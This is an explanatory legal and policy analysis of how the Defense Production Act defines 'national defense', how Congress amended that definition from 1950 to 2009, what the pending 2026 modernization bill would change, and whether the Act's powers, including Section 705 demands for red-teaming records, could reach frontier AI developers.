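# What "national defense" means in the Defense Production Act, and whether it covers frontier AI

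## What is the Defense Production Act, and why does its definition of national defense matter?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a United States federal law that lets the President, for the sake of national defense, put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, pay to build up production that the country lacks, and demand information from firms. Presidents have used it for munitions, ventilators and infant formula. The Act covers such different uses because Section 702 defines "national defense" to include much more than the armed forces. Congress has rewritten that definition several times, and whether the Act covers the most capable AI systems depends largely on it.

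Congress passed the Act on September 8, 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. President Truman had told Congress that the country urgently needed more troops, supplies and equipment, and that its military and economic preparedness were inseparable. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the drafters worked from the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, under which the executive branch had regulated industry during World War II. Much of that authority had lapsed after 1945.

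The 1950 law gave the President much broader powers than today's Act does. Besides steering defense production, he could requisition property, ration consumer goods, cap wages and prices, force settlements in some labor disputes and control credit. Congress let four of the law's seven titles lapse in 1953 and kept Titles I, III and VII. The congressional committees that handle banking and finance, rather than the armed services committees, still have jurisdiction over the Act, a remnant of its original scope.

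### The three surviving titles

Title I lets the government require a company to accept its order and fill it before other work, though the regulations leave some practical exemptions. The government can also give priority to a contract between two private firms, such as a prime contractor and its supplier, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020, for example, the health department used Title I in a $489.4 million contract for General Motors to produce 30,000 ventilators (Levin 2025, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee). Smaller uses are common too. After the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months, for work such as building housing and restoring power.

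Title III lets the President make or guarantee loans, make purchases or commit to them, pay subsidies, and install government equipment in private plants. In October 2024, the health department awarded about $17.5 million to a company to make ingredients for essential medicines in the United States. Unlike Title I, Title III does not compel companies to take part. It has grown quickly. Congress put about $952 million into the fund behind Title III in the ten fiscal years to 2019. Since then it has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act as a whole, $10 billion of it for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

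Title VII contains the general provisions, including the definitions, the expiry date, the power to collect information (Section 705) and the power to approve voluntary agreements among companies (Section 708). The government uses Section 705 mostly to survey industries. In November 2026 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what holds back 3D printing in defense production. Newsroom America, which reposts the department's notices, categorizes the announcement under the Act.

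### Where the phrase "national defense" does its work

Each of these powers contains the phrase "national defense" or depends on it, though the strength of the link varies. In Section 101(a), the core of Title I, *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) authorizes the President to give priority to contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The same test applies to the power to allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III uses a stricter word, "essential". Loans under Section 302 must address shortfalls in things "essential for the national defense", and Section 303, which covers purchases and other support, also uses "essential".

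Section 708 sets a low bar by letting the President consult industry and approve voluntary agreements "to help provide for the national defense". Companies that take part gain a legal defense if they are later accused of breaking antitrust or contract law. Without it, rivals that agree on production would ordinarily risk an antitrust suit.

Section 705 depends on the definition of national defense only indirectly. It lets the President obtain information, including by subpoena, that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. It also covers studies of how well the country's industrial base can support the national defense. The industrial base means the domestic sources that supply, or could supply, what national defense requires. The government may therefore seek information that serves the Act's purposes, as set by the definition,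 without first buying or funding anything.

A wider definition therefore widens every power. When Congress added "homeland security" to it in 2009, it enlarged the set of programs for which agencies could place priority orders, make loans, subpoena records and bring competitors together. A wider definition matters less under Title III, which has its own conditions and whose loans and guarantees also need money that Congress has appropriated in advance. Sections 101(a) and 705 contain few other conditions, so there the definition is the main limit on the President's power over private companies.

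Critics think the definition has become a weaker limit on the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" has turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention, which presidents of both parties use to subsidize favored industries.

### Who decides, and what a refusal costs

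The word "deems" in Section 101(a) makes the President's own judgment the test. A company resisting an order would probably not succeed by showing that the order was unwise. It would have a better chance arguing that the program fell outside the Act's definition of national defense, or that the order broke one of the Act's express limits.

Title I has a few such limits, including an exclusion for contracts of employment. Section 104 rules out wage and price controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution. It also bars officials from using Title I to require private persons to help with chemical or biological warfare work unless the President or a cabinet-level designee authorizes it. Under Section 101(b), the President may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense,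 and that defense needs for it cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 report describes these findings as a condition on Title I as a whole. However, the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market, so an ordinary priority order needs no finding of scarcity.

Title III formally requires more. Before using Section 303, the President must determine in writing that the item is essential to the national defense, that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help, and that the chosen measure is the most cost-effective and practical one. Only the President may make this determination. However, the requirement does not apply during a national emergency, which the President can declare.

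Cabinet departments exercise most of the Act's powers. President Obama's Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which is still in force, divides the Title I power among six secretaries by subject. Agriculture has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transportation and Defense has water. Commerce has everything else, which would presumably include software and computing services. The secretaries can use the power only to support programs that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Commerce runs the main system of priority orders, mostly on behalf of the military, and holds the President's power to collect information. The order gives the Title III powers to the head of every agency that buys for national defense, except for the determinations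 that the President must make personally.

Section 103 makes it a crime to willfully disobey Title I, or a rule or order under it, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would matter little to a large company, but the prison term might deter its executives.

### The sunset date

Most of the Act is temporary. It has had a sunset clause since 1950, now in Section 717, and Congress has renewed it more than 50 times, often for only a few months. The 2018 renewal expired on September 30, 2025, and most of the Act lapsed until November 12, when the President signed a funding law that extended it to January 30, 2026. A December 2025 defense law then extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

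In August 2026 the Service still gave September 30 as the Act's expiration date, but Congress has since extended it. Section 2004 in the second division of the stopgap funding bill, H.R. 6500, replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in Section 717(a) of the Act (Congressional Record, September 1, 2026). The House cleared the bill by 370 votes to 48 on September 1, and the President signed it the next day (Smith, 2026). As of early December 2026, the Act remains in force through December 11.

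It is unclear whether the Act will be renewed after that. Government funding runs out on the same day, and at the end of November *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described another stopgap, lasting into February or March, as the most likely outcome. A stopgap would not renew the Act automatically. It would need a separate provision like Section 2004. In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that includes a longer renewal, to September 30, 2031, but as of August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

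Parts of the Act would survive a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent sections: the limits in Section 104, a shield from liability for companies that comply with orders under the Act, the voluntary agreements of Section 708, and the government's review of foreign takeovers. A 1975 law also preserves a separate Title I power over energy supplies. The power to demand information under Section 705 would expire, because that section is not on the list.

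Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts two lapses in the Defense Production Act in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and one in 2025. Congress backdated the 1991 renewal to cover the whole first lapse.

### Frontier models, dual use and red-teaming

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of text and other data, and customers use the same model for writing, programming, research and many other tasks. A model can lose its frontier status within months as the technology improves.

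Some of these models' abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both ordinary civilian purposes and military or harmful ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its products and can also help an intruder break into them. Developers look for such dangers by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harmful or unintended things and recording what happens. Those records stay with the developer unless it chooses to share them or a law requires it to. Section 705 is the provision of the Act that could require it.

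## How did Congress widen the definition, and what change is pending?

Congress defined "national defense" very broadly in 1950, replaced that definition in 1953 with a short list of programs, and left the list almost unchanged for nearly 40 years. Most of the widening came between 1992 and 2009, so Grabow's phrase "ever-expanding definition" fits only part of the history. Congress has not changed the definition since 2009, although presidents have used the Act much more often, especially since 2020. A pending House bill would extend the definition to public health emergencies.

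| Year | Public Law | Change to the definition | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 81-774 | Activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any agency "directly or indirectly concerned" with defense | Korean War |
| 1953 | 83-95 | A list of programs instead: military and atomic energy production or construction, foreign military aid, stockpiling, directly related activity | End of the Korean War |
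| 1970 | 91-379 | "Space" added | Apollo program |
| 1992 | 102-558 | "Atomic" dropped before "energy" in a rewrite of Section 702 | End of the Cold War |
| 1994 | 103-337 | Emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act added | Repeal of the 1950 civil defense law |
| 2003 | 108-195 | Critical infrastructure protection and restoration added | September 11 attacks |
| 2009 | 111-67 | Homeland security, and critical infrastructure aid to foreign nations, added | Counterterrorism |

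### Agencies in 1950, programs in 1953

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally defined national defense by the agencies engaged in it. According to *Mission Critical* (Nicastro, 2024), a Congressional Research Service analyst's written testimony to a House subcommittee, the definition covered "the operations and activities of the armed forces", the Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency that then ran the nuclear weapons program) and "any other Government department or agency directly or indirectly concerned with the national defense". It also covered activities under the Mutual Defense Assistance Act of 1949, through which the United States armed its allies.

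Read literally, this wording covered almost any subject. If a department was even indirectly concerned with defense, all its operations and activities seemed to qualify. In 1950 that would have included much of the executive branch, because President Truman gave mobilization duties to the departments responsible for food, fuel and commerce.

However, the definition was also circular, since it defined national defense by referring to agencies concerned with the national defense. A court might have resolved this by giving the phrase its ordinary meaning, roughly preparation for war. Under that reading, the 1950 text allowed a broad range of agencies to take part but only for a fairly narrow purpose, so a priority order for hurricane repairs, which today's definition allows, would have been hard to justify.

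Congress replaced this wording on June 30, 1953, about four weeks before the Korean armistice. The new definition covered programs for military and atomic energy production or construction, military assistance to any foreign nation, stockpiling, and directly related activity. The amendment added construction, foreign military assistance and stockpiling, according to the U.S. Code amendment notes reprinted by CustomsMobile.

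Those additions widened the definition a little. For instance, foreign military aid no longer had to fall under the 1949 law. But Congress also deleted the clause about any agency concerned with defense, which contained the word "indirectly." After 1953 an activity outside the listed programs qualified only if it was directly related to them, and the words "directly related" are still in the law. The deletion of "indirectly" counts against any argument today that an indirect benefit to the military is enough.

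### Space in 1970, energy in 1992

In August 1970, about a year after the first Moon landing, Congress added the word "space" to the definition of "national defense". The space program was partly civilian, but many of its contractors also worked on missiles and military aircraft. The same law added a definition of "defense contractor" to Section 702.

The definition still did not list civilian energy when Arab oil producers embargoed the United States in October 1973. Congress left the definition unchanged and created a separate power through the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which added Section 101(c) to Title I. It lets the President give priority to contracts, or allocate materials, equipment and services, to maximize domestic energy supplies. The subsection begins "Notwithstanding any other provision of this Act", so an order under it does not have to promote the national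 defense as Section 702 defines it. Instead, the President must find that the materials, equipment or services are scarce, critical and essential to producing or conserving energy, or to building energy facilities. He must also find that he cannot reasonably achieve the goal without using the power.

In 1980, after the Iranian revolution caused a second oil shock, Congress designated energy a "strategic and critical material" under the Act. This also left the definition of national defense unchanged. The designation gave the President no new power to allocate or price fuels, or to go into energy production. In 2009 Congress deleted the limit on production but kept the one on allocation and pricing.

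Congress rewrote all of Section 702 in 1992, removing "atomic" from the definition of national defense and changing its opening phrase to "military and energy production or construction". The amendment notes record no change to the definition between 1970 and 1992, so "atomic" remained through both oil shocks. Since 1992, on the usual reading, a program to produce oil, gas or electricity has counted as national defense without any link to weapons or reactors. The new wording makes it much easier to justify decisions like the President's determination in October 2026 that shortfalls in energy production were a national defense risk (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

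### Disasters, infrastructure and terrorism, 1994 to 2009

Congress amended the definition in 1994 as part of a reorganization of civil defense. The Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950 had been the legal basis for preparing the population for nuclear attack. In the defense authorization law for fiscal 1995, Congress repealed that act and moved what remained into a new Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief. The authorization law also added a second sentence to the definition of national defense, extending it to "emergency preparedness activities conducted pursuant to title VI" of the Stafford Act.

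The link must have looked natural, because civil defense had always been close to national defense. But the new Title VI covered natural disasters and accidents as well as attacks, so preparing for hurricanes and earthquakes now counted as national defense. Without that provision, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would have had trouble defending the priority orders it issued after the hurricanes of 2017. Such orders remain a small part of the total. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, reported 120 priority-rated orders in 2022, according to Nicastro, while the Defense Department places about 300,000 in an average year.

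In December 2003, two years after the September 11 attacks, Congress added "and critical infrastructure protection and restoration" to the end of the same sentence. It also defined critical infrastructure to include both physical and computer systems. Private companies own most of this infrastructure in the United States, so the definition now covered protecting ordinary commercial systems, whether or not the military used them. This is probably the most important amendment for software.

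The *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2009* made the latest change to the definition. It replaced "military assistance to any foreign nation" with "military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation, homeland security". The United States was then paying to rebuild power and water systems in Iraq and Afghanistan, which may explain the addition of foreign infrastructure. Congress also added a definition of homeland security, which "includes" efforts to prevent terrorist attacks, reduce vulnerability to them, limit their damage and recover from them. All four items concern terrorism, so the term is narrower than the work of the Department of Homeland Security, unless "includes" leaves room for more.

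Congress explained its purposes in a new declaration of policy at the start of the Act. It found that the country's security depends on industry's ability to supply what is needed for "military conflicts, natural or man-caused disasters, or acts of terrorism", and that defense production depends on the competitiveness of the whole industrial economy. Congress also declared that domestic energy supplies should grow through renewable sources such as solar and wind power. That passage gives some support to President Biden's later use of the Act for clean energy, which some members of Congress opposed. Such findings create no powers, but a court may use them to interpret the provisions that do.

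### Wording and use

Between 1992 and 2009, Congress widened the definition four times and never narrowed it. Grabow's description is right for that period, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the Act's recent growth, because the use of the Act has not closely followed the definition's wording.

Congress added "space" to the definition in 1970, but Title III went unused from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, according to Nicastro. The Defense Department had 4 active Title III projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024. The variety of uses grew most after 2020, when the definition had already been the same for more than a decade. Funding did change, with Congress giving the Defense Production Act Fund over three times as much in the four fiscal years to 2023 as in the previous ten.

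The Act now covers more purposes than it did in the early 1950s, but it gives the president fewer powers. Four of its titles lapsed in 1953, and Congress formally repealed them in 2009, in the same law that added homeland security to the definition.

### "Critical technology" and the "industrial base"

Several other definitions in Section 702 determine how far the Act reaches. They matter most for support under Title III. Congress wrote most of them in 1992, when it was worried about the companies that supplied the armed forces. In 2009, it removed the military focus from many of them.

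The 1992 definition of "critical technology" covered technologies that appeared in certain government plans submitted under two other laws, as well as "such other emerging or dual use technology as may be designated by the President". Under that wording, a president could have designated AI as soon as it counted as emerging or dual-use, without first finding that the country's defense depended on it.

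In 2009 Congress replaced both parts with a single test. Critical technology now includes "any technology designated by the President to be essential to the national defense". Congress deleted the references to emerging and dual-use technologies, but this does not seem to exclude them. The new wording does not restrict the kind of technology, so a dual-use technology can qualify as easily as a purely military one. Section 303, which Congress restated in the same law, still lets the President support "the increased use of emerging technologies in security program applications" and the movement of such technologies from commercial research to defense uses.

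The 2009 change did make designation harder in one way, because the President must now judge the technology essential to the national defense as Section 702 defines it. A designation of AI would therefore have to rest on one of the listed programs, such as military production or infrastructure protection. Because Congress had just lengthened that list, the condition is probably not very demanding.

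Congress made a similar change to the definition of the industrial base. The 1992 definition of the "domestic defense industrial base" covered domestic sources that could supply national defense needs in peacetime, "graduated mobilization", national emergency or war. In 2009 Congress struck "defense" from the name and "graduated mobilization" from the list. The substance hardly changed, because the sources must still be ones that meet, or could be expected to meet, national defense requirements. But a company no longer has to think of itself as a defense supplier to fit the label, which matters for the industry studies that Section 705 allows.

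Other edits in 2009 also tended to widen the Act's scope. The definition of "critical component" had covered military equipment that the Secretary of Defense identified, and now covers equipment that the President identifies. Congress deleted the definitions of "essential weapon system" and "critical industry for national security". It added civil transportation and "other national defense programs and activities" to the definition of "services".

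The most recent amendment to Section 702, in the defense authorization law for fiscal 2024, changed the definition of "domestic source" so that certain businesses in Australia and the United Kingdom could receive Title III support, as businesses in Canada already could. It did not change the definition of "national defense."

### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

The next change may come from H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which would renew the Act to 2031. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on February 25, 2026 with two other Republicans and two Democrats. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0. The bill tracker wtfvote.us dates the vote to March 4 and the filing of the committee's report to April 15, while the Congressional Research Service dates the vote to April 15.

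The sponsors' approach seems to have changed over two years. In March 2024, Nicastro testified before a subcommittee of the same committee, at a hearing whose title included "Restoring National Security as the Focus" of the Act. Members of that subcommittee sponsored the 2026 bill, which would add public health to the definition of national defense. The committee's report explained the bill by citing "renewed interest" in the Act, as administrations used it more often for high-profile problems.

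The bill would add two phrases to the definition's second sentence. The first would make emergency preparedness include activities under Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the health secretary declare a public health emergency. The second, at the end of the sentence, is "public health emergency preparedness and response activities". It is broader because it does not mention Section 319 or any declaration. It would cover, for example, building vaccine capacity years before the next pandemic.

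The Congressional Research Service describes this as an expansion beyond military, homeland security and natural disaster purposes. In practice it would mostly bring the definition into line with how the Act has already been used. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act against COVID-19 under the present definition. A company that wanted to challenge such a use could cite the bill as a sign that the present definition does not cover public health. The argument would be weak, since courts give little weight to bills that Congress has not passed, and Congress funded the COVID-19 uses on the assumption that the definition covered them.

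The bill widens the Act's purposes but narrows several of its powers. It strikes "or appropriate" from the test in Section 101(a), so the President would have to deem a priority order necessary to promote the national defense. It makes a similar cut in Section 705, so he could demand information necessary to administer the Act, but no longer whatever he considers appropriate "in his discretion", and information for industry studies would have to be "essential" to them. A demand for an AI developer's red-teaming records would have to meet this stricter test. However, the maximum fine for refusing a Section 705 demand or disobeying a Title I order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Anyone bringing a civil suit to challenge an action under the Act would have to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

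It is less clear which powers the bill's emergency conditions would limit. Under those conditions, the powers could be used only to address a national emergency that the President has declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads the conditions as limits on Title I in general. But the bill places them in Section 101(b), which governs only control of the civilian market, so its text would not require an emergency for an ordinary priority order.

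The broader reading would also make all of the Defense Department's roughly 300,000 rated orders a year depend on a declared emergency. It seems unlikely that the whole committee voted for that.

On the narrower reading, the conditions would seldom apply. The Defense Department told Nicastro's agency that nobody had invoked the allocation power since 1974, though a program for using civilian airliners in a crisis still relies on it. The Department was presumably referring to military uses, since FEMA allocated scarce medical supplies during the pandemic. When the conditions did apply, the President could control a civilian market for up to a year, plus one extension of up to 180 days.

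The bill strikes the opening words "Notwithstanding any other provision of this Act" from Section 101(c), the 1975 energy provision. If a president then used that provision to control the distribution of fuel, the limits in Section 101(b), including the emergency conditions, would probably apply.

The bill would end the President's power under Title III to waive the required determinations and notices to Congress, a power Presidents Biden and Trump have both used. It would also limit the government to less than 15 percent of any company's shares, in response to the Defense Department's 2025 purchase of $400 million of stock in a rare earths producer.

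### What the bill would do about AI

The bill's changes to the definition do not mention AI or any other technology. The bill mentions AI in the duties of the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of cabinet secretaries and agency heads that Congress created in 2009 to coordinate use of the Act. The bill would give the committee a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology, which would decide which technologies to cover after considering AI, biotechnology, cryptography and quantum computing, materials science, semiconductors and space.

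The subcommittee would study how these technologies affect or could affect activities essential to national defense, and how agencies and companies could use them to work more efficiently and fill gaps in supply chains. The first task is broad enough to include the dangers of AI, while the second treats AI as a tool for production. Neither gives the subcommittee power over the companies that develop AI. The provision is therefore weak evidence about the scope of the Act, because its sponsors thought AI relevant to national defense but did not propose to regulate it through this law.

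Another provision, which could affect AI companies more directly, would let agencies that hold the Title I power waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. Instead of Section 702's definition of critical technology, the bill uses the one in the Act's rules on foreign takeovers, which relies on lists of export-controlled items and includes certain emerging technologies. Congress removed the word "emerging" from Section 702 in 2009, and this cross-reference would bring it back into part of Title I.

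### The attempt to attach it to the defense bill

In June 2026, before any separate vote on H.R. 7688, Davidson filed an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that would have added the whole bill to the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. Congress has often changed or renewed the Act through annual defense laws, including the 1994 and 2023 changes to Section 702 and the renewals in 2018 and December 2025.

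Other Republicans proposed to extend the Act without most of the reforms. Representative Palmer of Alabama filed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that would only have moved the sunset date to September 30, 2031. Representative Hill of Arkansas, who chairs the Financial Services Committee, proposed the same extension in an amendment with the same title (2026), which would also have deleted several references to the Act elsewhere in the defense bill. His committee had backed the full modernization bill unanimously, so he may have intended the simple extension as a fallback.

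The House Rules Committee allowed floor votes only on amendments it selected. The House had passed the defense bill by July 23, when House Republicans (2026) announced the result. None of the three proposals had become law by September, when Congress extended the Act to December 11 in the stopgap funding bill. H.R. 7688 itself has reached the Union Calendar, the list of bills waiting for a vote on the House floor, and wtfvote.us shows no action after that. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

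## What do the words of today's definition require?

Congress defined "national defense" in two sentences, which now make up Section 702(14). The first gives a list and says that the term "means" programs for:

- military production or construction
- energy production or construction
- aid to other countries, either military or for their critical infrastructure
- homeland security
- stockpiling
- space
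- any directly related activity

The second sentence of the definition says that the term "includes" emergency preparedness under title VI of the Stafford Act (the main federal disaster law) and critical infrastructure protection and restoration. A use of the Act has to serve at least one of the purposes in the definition, so a general benefit to the country or its economy is not enough.

### "Means" and "includes"

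Lawyers usually treat a definition that uses "means" as complete, but they treat "includes" as introducing examples or additions, which leaves room for things Congress did not list. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief by a Yale law student for the free-market Mercatus Center, takes this rule from *Reading Law*, a treatise by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Mehra applies it to the Act and concludes that "national defense" has only the meaning Section 702 gives it.

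Congress probably chose between "means" and "includes" on purpose. Of the 17 definitions in Section 702, ten use "means" and seven use "includes". The definition of national defense uses "means" in its first sentence and "includes" in its second. If "includes" made the whole definition open-ended, "means" would have no effect.

The second sentence of the definition adds to what the first covers. When Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, nothing in the first sentence covered hurricanes. Congress did use "includes" only to give examples in defining "small business concern", which "means" a firm that meets certain requirements and "includes" such firms owned by women. But the best reading of "national defense" is a closed list with two additions, though some items on the list are very broad.

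### "Programs" and "any directly related activity"

The Act does not define "program", and the definition's first sentence does not say that a program must belong to the government. Private companies produce most American energy. On a literal reading, an oil company's drilling plan would be a program for energy production, and would therefore count as national defense, even if no official had taken any interest in it.

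The rest of the Act suggests that "programs" means government programs. Section 2 refers to the preparedness effort "of the United States Government" and the programs it requires, and Section 708 refers to threats to the national defense "or its preparedness programs". Private production can still serve a government program, as private drilling can if the government sets up a program to increase drilling.

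For Title I, Executive Order 13603 turns the word into a practical test by requiring written determinations. According to Neenan and Nicastro, the Secretary of Defense makes them for military production, military aid and space, the Secretary of Energy for energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all other programs, including civil defense and keeping the government running in a crisis. A company that receives an order can therefore ask which determination supports it. However, a president can amend the executive order without Congress, so this is weaker protection than a rule in the statute would be.

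"Programs for" probably applies to every item in the first sentence of the definition, because "space" is not an activity and makes sense only as "programs for space". The second sentence does not repeat the phrase, so emergency preparedness and infrastructure protection may count even where no larger program exists.

The phrase "any directly related activity" extends the list, but only to activities closely tied to those already on it. Testing a fighter jet is directly related to producing it. Better mathematics teaching in schools might supply the aircraft industry with engineers in twenty years, but that link is too remote. A less obvious example comes from the executive order, which lets the Secretary of Energy approve programs for the distribution and use of energy. The definition mentions only production and construction, so the order must rely on the idea that delivering energy is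 directly related to producing it.

The phrase "any directly related activity" comes at the end of the first sentence, before Congress mentions emergency preparedness or domestic infrastructure. Read strictly, an activity related to infrastructure protection must therefore itself be protection or restoration to qualify. This limit matters less for priority orders under Section 101(a), which need only promote the national defense. An order for pumps to keep a city's water system running can promote infrastructure protection even though making pumps is not itself protection.

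### Homeland security, stockpiling and energy

The word "includes" leaves the definition of homeland security open, but lawyers usually expect unlisted items to resemble the listed ones, which all concern terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security both works against terrorist financing and collects customs, but only the first would probably qualify. Section 2 gives this limit some support because it mentions acts of terrorism separately from military conflicts and disasters. A foreign government's cyberattack on a water utility fits the infrastructure phrase better than homeland security.

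The definition doesn't say what "stockpiling" applies to. Read literally, the word would cover any stockpile, including the surplus cheese that the government once bought to support milk prices. But the policy statement in Section 2 refers to stockpiling "strategic materials" to meet essential defense requirements, and under Title III certain surplus metals and minerals go to the National Defense Stockpile. These passages suggest that the word refers to storing goods the country would need in an emergency.

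Mehra reads the energy item as covering energy for "essential defense efforts", but the definition doesn't contain that link to defense. One finding in Section 2 refers to energy supplies "for national defense needs", which supports this reading, but the next finding treats a larger domestic energy supply as a way to maintain industry in general. On the words alone, a government program to build power plants for ordinary customers is a program for energy construction.

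### What counts as emergency preparedness?

The second sentence covers emergency preparedness activities only if they are conducted "pursuant to title VI" of the Stafford Act. A supermarket chain's own hurricane plan would not qualify unless it was part of an activity under that title.

Neenan and Nicastro quote the title's definition of emergency preparedness, which covers work both before and after a disaster. It includes measures to get ready for a hazard or reduce the harm it does to civilians, to handle the emergency conditions it creates, and to make urgent repairs to vital utilities and facilities that it has damaged.

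Mehra explains that a hazard is an emergency or disaster resulting from a natural disaster or from an accidental or man-caused event. The title does not make clear how serious the event must be, so Mehra looks to the activities the title mentions, such as stockpiling, warning systems, firefighting, and searching for unexploded bombs. From these, Mehra infers that "accidental" refers to events like industrial accidents and "man-caused" to deliberate acts such as terrorism, sabotage, and military attack.

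This account is sensible for typical cases. But a chemical plant explosion could come from recklessness, which is neither an accident in the usual sense nor sabotage, and the title would surely cover it. The words limit the type of cause very little. They more firmly require that an event threaten civilians and amount to an emergency or disaster.

### Infrastructure: protection of what, from what and by whom?

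A physical or computer system is critical infrastructure if it is "so vital to the United States" that its degradation or destruction would have a "debilitating impact on national security". National security here includes national economic security and national public health or safety, but is not limited to them. The national electricity grid would clearly qualify, but a single clinic would not, because its closure would harm its patients without weakening the country.

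The test applies to systems and assets rather than to companies or whole industries. A telephone company's network might be critical infrastructure, but the phone cases it sells would not be.

According to Mehra, Congress was mainly concerned with terrorism when it added the infrastructure phrase. But it named no particular threat, and the word "protection" also fits storms, hackers and failing equipment. It is less clear whether the word covers protecting a domestic supplier from cheap imports. People do use it that way, but Congress paired protection with restoration, which suggests keeping systems running or getting them working again. Support for a struggling supplier would qualify more easily if the grid could not get spare parts from anyone else.

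The definition also doesn't say who must do the protecting. It matters little whether a utility's protection of its own systems counts as national defense, because the Act gives its powers to the President and the officials he chooses. The more important question is whom those officials may direct. A priority order for equipment that a utility needs is easy to justify. A demand on the maker of a product that someone else might use against the utility, such as an AI model that finds software flaws, is harder to justify. Preventing an attack at its source is a form of protection, but the maker neither owns the infrastructure nor supplies it.

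### Does the infrastructure phrase stand alone?

The definition's second sentence covers "emergency preparedness activities conducted pursuant to title VI" of the Stafford Act "and critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Because there is no comma before "and critical", readers could take infrastructure protection as a separate item, or as something that counts only when it is part of Stafford Act activities.

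If infrastructure protection is separate from the Stafford Act, an agency can use the Defense Production Act to protect infrastructure against any threat, with or without the Federal Emergency Management Agency. If it depends on the Stafford Act, the agency must act under title VI of that act and identify a hazard that threatens civilians. A program to replace aging pipeline controls, for instance, would then have to count as preparation for some disaster.

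The dependent reading has some support from the missing comma and from a finding in Section 2 about protecting and restoring infrastructure operations "under emergency conditions". Congress could also have put domestic infrastructure in the first sentence, where it put infrastructure aid to foreign nations in 2009.

The evidence for a separate item is much stronger. People conduct activities pursuant to laws, not pursuant to "protection", so the 2003 phrase does not fit grammatically after "pursuant to". The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Sec. 2152* (2010) also show that the 1994 sentence ended with the Stafford Act and was complete without the phrase. The definition of critical infrastructure added with the phrase does not mention that act.

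Courts also try to avoid readings that make an amendment pointless. Title VI already covered emergency repairs to vital utilities, so the 2003 amendment would add little under the dependent reading.

Other parts of the Act fit the separate reading. Section 301 lists a "provider of critical infrastructure" among the borrowers whose loans the government may guarantee. Section 708(c)(3) relaxes some steps for voluntary agreements needed after "an event that degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". Neither provision mentions the Stafford Act.

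The Congressional Research Service also describes the two phrases as separate additions. The pending H.R. 7688 would put commas around the infrastructure phrase and make it one item in a list. Its drafters seem to have assumed that the phrase was already separate, though a bill that has not passed cannot settle what the current law means.

Even if a court chose the dependent reading, little would change in many cases. Title VI covers man-caused events and preparation for them, so an agency could still use the Act to prepare for an attack on the grid. The main programs to lose coverage would be those against slow decline and those that agencies run outside title VI.

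### The linked definitions

Section 702 also defines other terms that determine what the government can order, buy or support.

| Term | Verb | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | means | Physical or computer systems and assets whose loss would debilitate national security |
| Critical technology | includes | Any technology the President designates as essential to the national defense |
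| Materials | includes | Raw materials, components, products and other supplies, plus technical information and services ancillary to their use |
| Services | includes | Any effort needed for or incidental to making or using industrial resources or critical technology items, building facilities, civil transportation, or other national defense programs |
| Industrial resources | means | Materials, services, processes and manufacturing equipment needed for an efficient and modern national defense industrial base |

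Of the five terms, only "critical infrastructure" appears in the definition of national defense. The other four describe things the government can use to serve the listed purposes, so their breadth adds no new purpose. Chocolate is a "material", for example, but an order for it promotes the national defense only if the chocolate serves a listed purpose, as it would in military rations or disaster relief.

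Three of these definitions refer to national defense. A technology must be essential to national defense, industrial resources must support the national defense industrial base, and the last kind of service must belong to national defense programs. A narrow reading of Section 702(14) would therefore narrow these terms too.

The President does not have to follow any set procedure to designate a critical technology. Because the definition says "includes", some technologies might qualify without a designation, but Congress gave no test for identifying them. A designation can make products that use the technology eligible for Title III support, subject to that title's other conditions, but it does not bring the developer's whole business within the definition of national defense.

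How these terms apply to software is less certain. Most of the examples of materials are physical, and the definition covers technical information only when it is ancillary to using some other material. But the list includes "products" without requiring them to be tangible, and a company that runs software for customers is providing a service. This uncertainty may not matter for priority orders, because Section 101(a) covers "contracts or orders" in general.

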